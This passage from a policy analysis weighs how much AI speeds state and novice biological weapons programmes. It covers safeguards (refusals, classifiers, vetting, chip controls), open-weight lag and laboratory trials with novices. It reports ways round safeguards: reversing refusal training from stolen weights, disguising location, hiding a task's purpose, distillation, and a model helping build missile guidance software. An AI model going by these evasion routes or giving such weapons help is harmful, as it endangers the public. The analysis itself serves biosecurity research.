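Others think this view gives too much weight to tacit knowledge. Cross and Carus cite two 2025 works, by Brent and McKelvey and by Luckey and colleagues, which argue that people have exaggerated how much protection tacit knowledge and AI firms' safeguards offer. The idea predates these works. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an earlier article that described synthetic biology, the effort to make biology easier to engineer, as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". But *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) listed the belief that such advances put biology within anyone's reach among the field's "myths". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that commentators have made similar predictions about each new technique since the 1980s.

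A run of premature predictions is a reason for doubt, but AI, unlike earlier techniques such as gene-editing kits, can discuss what went wrong in an experiment. According to Bergen, the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned in June 2026 that some AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. Answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out, but the result suggests that some of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts this for one kind of tacit knowledge but not for the rest.

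This dispute usually concerns novices, who lack the skill to use good advice or to spot bad advice. A state's scientists can do both, so the objection that AI makes mistakes is weaker in their case. They also gain least from basic explanations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, records the same split. Some participants thought that design tools could shorten the cycle of designing, testing and revising. Others replied that experimental variability and gaps in biological data would limit this gain. One participant noted that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Older sceptical assessments are dated in the same way. Lentzos and colleagues cited a 2023 British intelligence judgement that AI was equivalent to an extremely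 junior analyst, which is no longer a fair description.

### How much time AI could save

The argument about pinch points can be put as simple arithmetic. Let T be the number of years a programme would take without AI, f the share of that time that goes on work AI can speed up, and s the number of times faster that work becomes. The rest of the programme takes as long as before, which is T × (1 − f) years. The faster part takes T × f ÷ s. Subtracting both from T gives:

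time saved = T × f × (1 − 1/s)

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much speeding up one part of a computer program speeds up the whole.

As an illustration only, suppose that a programme takes 10 years (T) and that AI makes 30% of the work (f) three times faster (s). Three years of work then take one, and the programme saves two years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the programme would save only three years, because the other seven would not change. The table gives the years saved in a ten-year programme for other invented values.

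| Share of work AI speeds up (f) | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.4 | 6 |

Better models soon save little extra time if they only do the same tasks faster. If AI can speed up 30% of the work (f = 0.3), doing that share ten times faster instead of three times faster saves only about another eight months. Raising f to 0.6 while keeping the speed-up at three times saves two more years.

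Stepnogorsk offers a rough real example. If the three years of local experiments were part of the five, as they seem to have been, AI that could not shorten those experiments would have saved at most two years, and only by completely replacing the visiting scientists. But Stepnogorsk involved the transfer of a finished weapon between two Soviet sites in the last century, and nobody has published an estimate of f or s for a whole programme.

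The formula also implies that restricting AI can delay a programme by at most the time AI would have saved it. If AI would save two years, denying the programme every useful model would delay it by two years.

### Where the formula breaks down

The weakest assumption is that f stays the same. AI cannot make an organism grow faster, but it might reduce the number of experiments a team needs by ruling out poor candidates in advance. Testing would then take less time overall, and part of the seven years in the example would no longer be fixed. Bajema and Zarka expect AI's role in the physical work to grow as developers combine it with robotics, and think that within five to ten years it could move from making existing processes more efficient to enabling new capabilities.

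The formula can also overstate the benefit. It treats a programme as a single sequence of tasks, whereas real programmes do many things at once. If AI speeds up a design team that was already waiting for the production plant, the programme finishes no sooner. Checking for a model's errors and teaching staff to use it also take time. If a government has to recruit AI specialists into a secret programme, more people could reveal it.

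The formula also assumes that the programme would eventually have succeeded without AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the Iraqi and South African programmes never came close, at least to weapons for large-scale use. For programmes like these, the main issue is whether AI would have raised the chance of success at all, which a figure for years saved doesn't measure. Much of what held them back was bad management, which AI seems unlikely to fix.

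The hardest case is a weapon that the state could not have made by any older method. There is no T for such a weapon, because the programme would never have finished without AI. Bergen reports that in August 2026 Stanford University scientists announced an AI program that had designed 16 new viruses, which the scientists then made. None was a pathogen, and the scientists hope such viruses could treat disease by killing bacteria. Bergen adds that this work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories. These requirements would exclude most terrorists, but not a state that already has the laboratories.

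A state would still have to test a new design, and some of the tacit knowledge its teams had built up on older agents would not carry over. Nobody outside government knows whether any state has tried to develop such a design. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases and little good data on the use of AI in weapons programmes of any kind. The experts they interviewed doubted that many states would want to experiment, because governments that have sought such weapons have tended to stay with methods they already knew. If those experts are wrong, restricting design tools could delay a state by far more than two or three years.

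## How AI restrictions work, and what they cost a determined state

Companies and regulators restrict AI at several points, from the answers a chatbot gives to the sale of the chips it runs on. Most of these measures target individuals. A government has alternatives that an individual lacks, including its own laboratories, data and computing centres. How long a restriction delays a government depends on how much worse those alternatives are than the AI system it cannot use.

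### Refusals and filters

Developers of commercial language models start by restricting the model itself. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, they can remove dangerous material from the training data and then train the model to decline certain requests. But much of the knowledge that could help to make a weapon also helps to make vaccines, so heavy filtering makes a model worse at medicine. The model may still infer the missing information from harmless material. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, and someone who has the weights can reverse the training.

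Filters, usually called classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first applied its strictest filters in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that these filters block a narrow class of potentially harmful information, and that staff also monitor all the company's models for signs of misuse. The company says that it concentrates on non-experts, and that governments know more than it does about what hostile actors are planning.

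Refusals and filters withhold fairly little from a state with its own experts. They block explanations and practical advice on a small set of topics, which is the help experienced scientists need least. Much of a weapons scientist's other work, such as analysing data or writing software, looks like ordinary biology. A filter strict enough to stop that work would also stop many legitimate researchers, and the Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that filters can already block many innocent scientific questions.

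### Checking who the user is

Developers also look at who is asking, because the same question can have an innocent or a hostile purpose. Some block users in countries under international sanctions, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a way to keep powerful models from states suspected of having biological weapons programmes. It concedes that users can disguise their location and that sanctions lists don't perfectly match the real threats. Developers can also require proof of identity before unlocking certain capabilities, though criminals can get past this with stolen identities.

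A government has less need to steal an identity because it issues passports, registers companies and employs professors. A published scientist at a civilian institute is the kind of user a vetting scheme is supposed to admit. An organisation like Biopreparat, the Soviet programme's civilian front, could probably pass such checks today. Vetting works better against lone individuals, who have no institution to vouch for them.

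@IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) relays an account by Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, of a US attempt to restrict a model by nationality. An export order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans. A government can therefore quickly withdraw a model that runs on a company's servers, but in this case it could not do so selectively.

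### Withheld models and stolen weights

A company may also withhold a capability from the general public. Anthropic does not give the public access to protein design and some other research-biology capabilities of its most advanced model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Other developers release a model in stages, beginning with a few selected researchers under close monitoring. These policies withhold the newest capabilities, including some an expert would want. They also mean that comparisons between publicly available models can understate how far other systems trail the strongest ones.

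All these measures depend on the model's weights staying on the company's servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters or logs. Few individuals could break into a leading AI company, but several governments have intelligence services that specialise in such work, so guarding the weights is the one company measure whose main opponents are states. The United States has no comprehensive federal system for mandating weight security standards, according to the Belfer Center paper, so American developers largely set their own.

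A state can also imitate a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means training a new model on large numbers of the original's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes one case of illicit distillation involving its most advanced class of models. Distillation requires sustained access to the original model, so the company that runs it has some chance of noticing.

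### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The simplest substitute for a restricted model is an open-weight one. The strongest open-weight models are overwhelmingly Chinese and include Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), which summarises a Mozilla report. American companies and regulators therefore have little say in their release. Goldsmith writes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that many AI laboratories outside the United States have not committed to the biological-risk standards that leading American developers describe.

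In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. Newer estimates are similar. In September Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that each kind of model can complete with a 50% success rate. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open model took to match a score a closed model had already reached. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

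None of these figures measures the gap in biology, and the gap varies with the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer one for computer security. According to @IT, Mozilla's first report found open models nearly equal in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but weaker in reasoning, searching long documents and tasks that need many steps. An expert team would probably gain most from the abilities in which open models are weaker, so relying on them may set it back somewhat more than four months.

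The largest open models are also hard to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for it. Mozilla says most people who have the largest open models cannot run them. On a general index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. The hardware requirement is a real barrier for a small group, but a defence ministry could probably find 64 chips, even if it had to take them from another project.

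Mozilla also calculates that open models' abilities are doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models' lag would eventually disappear. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Krikorian has described its report as partly advocacy. The lag could instead grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, which is up to them and the Chinese government.

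### What a four-month lag costs

The time-saved formula can be adapted to put a figure on this delay. Let L be the lag in months and s the number of times faster AI makes a piece of work. Suppose that a programme spends the whole lag on work that AI could speed up, but has no AI. It completes L months of work, which would have taken only L ÷ s months with the model. The difference is:

delay = L × (1 − 1/s)

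If the lag is four months and AI makes the work three times faster, the delay is 4 × (1 − 1/3), or about 2.7 months, which is just over 2% of a ten-year programme. The speed-up is the same invented value as before, and the table applies it to each estimate of the lag.

| Estimate | Lag | Delay if AI makes work three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | 2.7 months |
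| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3.9 months |
| Barry, computer security only | 6–7 months | 4–4.7 months |

For a given speed-up, the formula probably overstates the loss. A real programme would use an older open-weight model during those months, which is much better than having no model. If its staff were growing organisms or building a plant at the time, they would lose little or nothing by waiting.

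A more powerful AI would lengthen the delay, up to a maximum of four months if it did the work instantly. A steady four-month lag cannot delay a programme by more than that, however quickly models improve, because a government that did nothing for four months would then get the same models, in the same order, as an unrestricted programme that had started four months earlier.

A much longer lag would matter more. In the earlier ten-year example, AI could speed up three years of the work and save two. A state with no substitute for three years or more would lose that entire saving. A restriction therefore affects an established programme most when it covers a capability that nobody else will offer for years, which isn't currently true of general language models. Similarly, a government that stole the weights of a released model would gain only a few months over one that waited for a comparable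 open model. This makes theft less attractive unless the developer has withheld the model from release.

### Biological data and design tools

Restricting specialised design tools could cause the longest delays, because these tools might make possible a weapon that older methods could not. The surveys cited earlier found that they also have the fewest restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that refusals and monitoring remain theoretical for these tools, partly because dangerous outputs are difficult to define. A filter can compare a chatbot's answer with a list of forbidden subjects, but a design tool may return only a sequence, and nobody knows its effects for certain until someone tests it.

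Developers control access to some of the tools, and more of them now leave certain data out of training. According to Axios, a report by RAND, an American research organisation, goes further and recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for biological tools and data sets. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says that companies already restrict much of their own data, and that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities. She proposes tiers of access, in which only legitimate scientists could obtain the data most open to misuse. Axios notes that this might slow research on new medicines.

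Such tiers would apply mainly to data and tools that researchers have not yet published. A government may already have copies of the rest, and it can generate data in its own laboratories. Restricting new data could still slow it down, particularly if the data came from experiments too large for one country to repeat in secret. There is no published figure for how long the delay would last, because nobody has measured a lag for biological design tools as Epoch AI and Mozilla have for language models.

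Language models can make biological design tools easier to use, so model developers have some influence over tools they do not own. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) finds that general models now write code well enough to make biological software more accessible than it was in mid-2025. Some of the experts it consulted also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. Such caution hinders a beginner more than a state, which can hire people who already know how to use the software. Coding is also one of the areas in which open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones.

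### Chip controls on China

American controls on AI chips target states directly. They began in October 2022 with limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China, to prevent it from using them to modernise its armed forces. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided countries into tiers, limited the computing power most could buy and covered exports of some model weights. Gupta and Reddie (2026) recount in *The LLM Mirage* that the Trump administration announced within four months that it would rescind the framework. The framework was never enforced, and the administration formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

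The United States loosened its policy on chip sales in December 2025, when President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Officials would review each application separately, an outside US laboratory would test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half the number of chips it shipped to American customers.

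Beijing then became an obstacle too, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s arrived only in August 2026, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times.

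Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that amount is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and the countries covered include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the department sees a high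 risk of diversion.

### Why small biological models escape chip controls

The threshold of 750 chips makes sense for large language models. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take 750 H100 chips more than four years at their theoretical top speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, which the same chips could perform in less than two days. Real training is slower, but the thousandfold difference between the two remains. Running a finished design tool generally takes far less computing power than training it.

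Gupta and Reddie make a similar argument about AI weapons in general. They think American policy has wrongly assumed that systems built with more computing power are more dangerous. As a result, they argue, chip controls protect against large models but not smaller, specialised ones. Their examples are military, such as the small models that Ukraine's armed forces run on modest hardware. The argument applies at least as well to biology, where good data and laboratory tests may matter more than the size of the model. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to judge a system by what it can do, using regularly updated tests.

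Chip controls can still limit how many large models a country trains and how many AI agents it runs at once. They might also affect other states indirectly, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese and slowing Chinese developers would lengthen the lag for every government that relies on downloading their work. But Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained the strong models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the controls. China also makes its own chips. Even in a severe shortage, a weapons programme would need only a small share of the national supply, and its government could give it priority.

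### State-linked users of commercial models

State-linked groups continue to use American commercial models even though open models are available. The best public evidence is Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, which describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments, and six cases in which people used it for conventional weapons work or related intelligence and procurement. Three of the six were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Several actors evaded the company's regional blocks or hid the purpose of their work. In a separate surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor, but the safeguards were less consistent when the purpose of each task was harder to see.

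The biological evidence is weaker. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report contains five case studies of dual-use biological research. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. The radio station WDBO reports that in one case the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Scientists also do such research for civilian reasons, and a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to need a grant application. The cases show that people sought help with research that could contribute to a weapon, but not that a government was trying to build one.

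Two cases outside biology show more clearly that banning a user doesn't disable what they have already built. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed on what it knew, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after he was banned.

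A company that cuts off a weapons engineer halfway through a project prevents only the help it would have given later. A state that used a commercial model for early design work in biology could also keep the results, but a long programme would face new problems for years afterwards, so losing access would hinder it more than a short project.

Some of these users went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that they found it better than the free alternatives, though others may have chosen it for convenience. Only the distillation case involved Anthropic's most advanced models. The report covers only activity that the company detected on its own service, so it cannot show how often states use such models or how much they do with models that nobody monitors.

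### What restrictions can still achieve

The logs that providers keep may be the most useful result of restricting commercial models. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons work of this kind by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. In the Yemeni case, a private company could see the software, the aims and a failed test. Similar information about a biological programme would be very valuable.

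Logs are still poor evidence of who is responsible. Anthropic could not connect one Chinese weapons project to a specific organisation. It judged a Russian team building a drone swarm to be freelancers and could not verify their claims of government funding. A careful government would keep its weapons scientists off American services, so logs are more likely to reveal contractors and careless officials. Banning an account also stops the company from seeing what its owner is doing. An intelligence agency might sometimes prefer the company to keep watching, but the company would then knowingly be serving a weapons programme.

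Restrictions could also matter more in a crisis than over ten years. A delay of 2.7 months matters little to a long-running programme, but a government that needed to solve a technical problem during a war might have only a few weeks, and a model that became available four months later would come too late. The June order shows how quickly Washington can have a hosted model switched off. The other side would keep every open-weight model it had downloaded, so it would lose only the difference in capability between those and the best closed model. By Mozilla's figures, that difference is still substantial. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

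Restrictions would be more valuable if the lead held by the most advanced models grew from months to years, because a state would then have to do without the best systems for much of its programme. Companies could create such a lead by keeping their strongest biological capabilities private, provided that no foreign developer matched them and published the result. A lead of a few months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. However, the figures for 2026 do not show that the lead in general models has begun to grow towards years.

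AI restrictions are most expensive for governments without an AI industry. China has its own developers and chipmakers. Iran and North Korea would have to obtain restricted chips indirectly, rent computing power abroad or persuade a friendlier government to provide it, and they would also need engineers to run the models. This would probably cost little compared with a weapons programme. But every front company, shipment and rented server involves more people who might talk and leaves more records for an intelligence agency to find.

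## How much AI helps less capable states and groups

If restrictions on AI delay a well-equipped weapons programme by only a few months, the case for them depends mostly on how they affect less capable states and groups. Supporters argue that few states, and hardly any groups, have managed to build biological weapons, and that a shortage of skill was one of the main reasons. They say AI may now supply part of that skill, so more actors may become able to build a weapon even if established programmes gain little.

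History supports the first two steps, although Aum Shinrikyo and several governments also managed their scientists badly, a problem AI would not have fixed. Researchers have begun to test the third. The conclusion is only about ability, and most people who have the ability don't want to use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. She finds it hard to say from so few cases whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

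The Federation of American Scientists separates "risk from diffusion" from "risk from amplification". Roughly, diffusion means more people gain a dangerous capability, and amplification means already capable people can do more. Researchers at the Belfer Center consider lower barriers for inexperienced actors the most immediate risk of misuse. However, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully raise the risk above what the internet already allowed. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but those models are now several generations old.

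### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. In summer 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

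The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted had also predicted one.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
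| Predicted by specialists and forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Participants with AI did better on most other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, the most successful of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability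 that AI helps at all is about 85%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large average benefit from the AI models tested unlikely.

Over the weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

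Anyone building a weapon would have to do work that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. But a determined person would have more than eight weeks and could learn to use the models better than participants, who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

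### What the models got wrong

The success rate may have been low because participants lacked practical skill, as sceptics would expect, or because the models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this in November 2026 with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks. For their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks.

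They focused on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. A language model should be good at this, since the choice can be made at a computer. The original analysis had suggested that the choice caused little trouble, because 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this stage requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

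About 41% of the people who had a workable plan could carry it out, although nobody had taught them how. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right answer may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one task. Even so, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures that people had attributed to poor manual skill.

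Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence of how much current models help. The internet-only group used no AI, so its results still give a rough idea of what an untrained person can do alone in eight weeks, which specialists had disputed before the trial.

### Tests since the trial

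No published laboratory trial has yet measured how much 2026 models help novices. Such trials are slow and expensive to run. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an essay from METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Developers released four leading models while the trial was under way. The essay's author, who helped to run the trial, would like to see about two such trials a year, each covering several models.

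For now, most tests take place at a computer. In a February 2026 paper described in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested novices on written biology problems that bear on security. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat specialists. That gain is much larger than the factor of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task.

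*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests a skill closer to what a research team needs. It gave AI agents real records from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, then compared each agent's choice with the scientists'. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test has only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one, but the result suggests that current systems still depend on someone who can judge what to try next.

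Agents also help people use specialised biological software that normally takes training to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but did worse when they had to identify the right tool from a realistic research problem. They could operate two tools, though not reliably. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help, so even a trained user might struggle to get good results.

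Computer-based tests may also overstate the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, explains that older tests use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. Everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, and a novice would encounter many of both.

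### How high is the tacit-knowledge barrier?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have given false reassurance because they overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such a project succeed. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that these gave accurate guidance on recovering a known virus. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

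Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Filippa Lentzos's group would object that having instructions does not make someone able to carry them out. They could point to Stepnogorsk, where full instructions were not enough. A chemical explosive is also a poor comparison, because living organisms respond to handling in ways that reagents do not. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote but did not have a novice follow it in a laboratory.

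The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Its participants had newer models than those Brent and McKelvey questioned, but hardly any completed the core tasks. Many also received wrong advice, which suggests that a specialist who asks precise questions can get much better answers than a beginner. These results weaken the claim that the 2024 models could already guide a novice through the work. However, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a skill that biologists traditionally learn from colleagues. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges assumptions about tacit knowledge. The 41% success rate among people who had a sound plan also challenges those assumptions.

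Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggests that some knowledge only seems tacit. He told Transformer that people may be unable to hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience to connect them to, whereas a language model can. That could explain why one 2025 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving.

The evidence now suggests that individual skill is a lower barrier than the sceptics believed, at least for some techniques, and better models should lower it further. But the sceptics' strongest argument was about teams and organisations, and no published laboratory trial has tested a team. Someone who can complete five separate tasks in a laboratory stocked by others is still far from running a programme.

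### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide when a model's chemical and biological weapons capabilities require stronger safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

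In September 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as having reached CB-1, as it already did with several earlier models, but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The first judgement need not conflict with the Active Site trial, which used much older models, and a company that waited for laboratory proof would apply its safeguards too late. The METR essay similarly argues that developers should build and refine safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop.

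Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on CB-2 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised how Anthropic reached it. The decision rested mainly on the opinions of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, who judged the model's strategy, ideas and technical advice. Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. The reviewers estimated that the human scientists in one existing test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also objected that Anthropic had reported no outside check of this conclusion, although it had arranged one for some other risks. They expect these weaknesses to matter more as models improve and the answer becomes less clear.

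CB-1 roughly matches the fear of diffusion, and CB-2 the fear that a capable team will go beyond older methods. A poor state that wants a known weapon fits neither definition well, because it would seek the kind of weapon that CB-1 covers but with far more money and protection than the people CB-1 describes. A test of how much a model helps an individual may therefore not show how much it helps a state.

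### A state with money but few experts

Nobody has run a trial with people who resemble the staff of such a programme, so what follows is inference. The government has a budget, secure sites and legal cover. It can give recruits years to learn, pay them to specialise and let them work together. These advantages should make its staff more likely to succeed than the novices in Massachusetts, even without AI. AI should also add less, because the government can buy some of the same help by hiring instructors or sending students abroad.

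AI might be most useful to a state that could pay for experts but fears that approaching them would expose its weapons programme. A foreign instructor might reveal the programme, and a student sent abroad might not come back. A model that runs on the government's own computers carries neither risk.

AI may also be more useful to a less capable state or group that already has a few experts. Written tests do not show conclusively whether trained people gain more than beginners, and Zhang and colleagues found a large gain for novices. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 on tasks related to biological threats, the accuracy of 50 biologists with doctorates rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, against 0.25 for 50 students with some experience of biology. Neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a clearer effect among biologists with doctorates who wrote protocols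 for a catastrophic scenario. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with its model and 0.37 with only the internet, though none produced a fully viable plan. These tests were on paper, and the advantage may be smaller in the laboratory, as it was for novices.

If, as the LabBench result suggests, an AI agent knows a great deal but needs hints about what to do next, a few competent biologists could supply the hints while the AI answered routine questions from a larger junior staff. That would ease the shortage of skilled staff that defines this kind of state. It fits Bajema and Zarka's survey, which puts scientists without weapons experience among the people AI helps most. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

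Simple arithmetic shows why actors in the middle could gain most. Let p be an actor's chance of producing a weapon without AI and u the factor by which AI multiplies that chance. The increase is:

gain = p × (u − 1)

The gain cannot exceed 1 − p, because a chance cannot be higher than 100%. The table uses invented chances and sets u at 1.4 for everyone. That is close to Hong and colleagues' estimate for a single task, which should not be applied to a whole programme.

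| Invented actor | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.04 |
| State with little capacity | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| Established programme | 95% | at most 100% | at most 5 |

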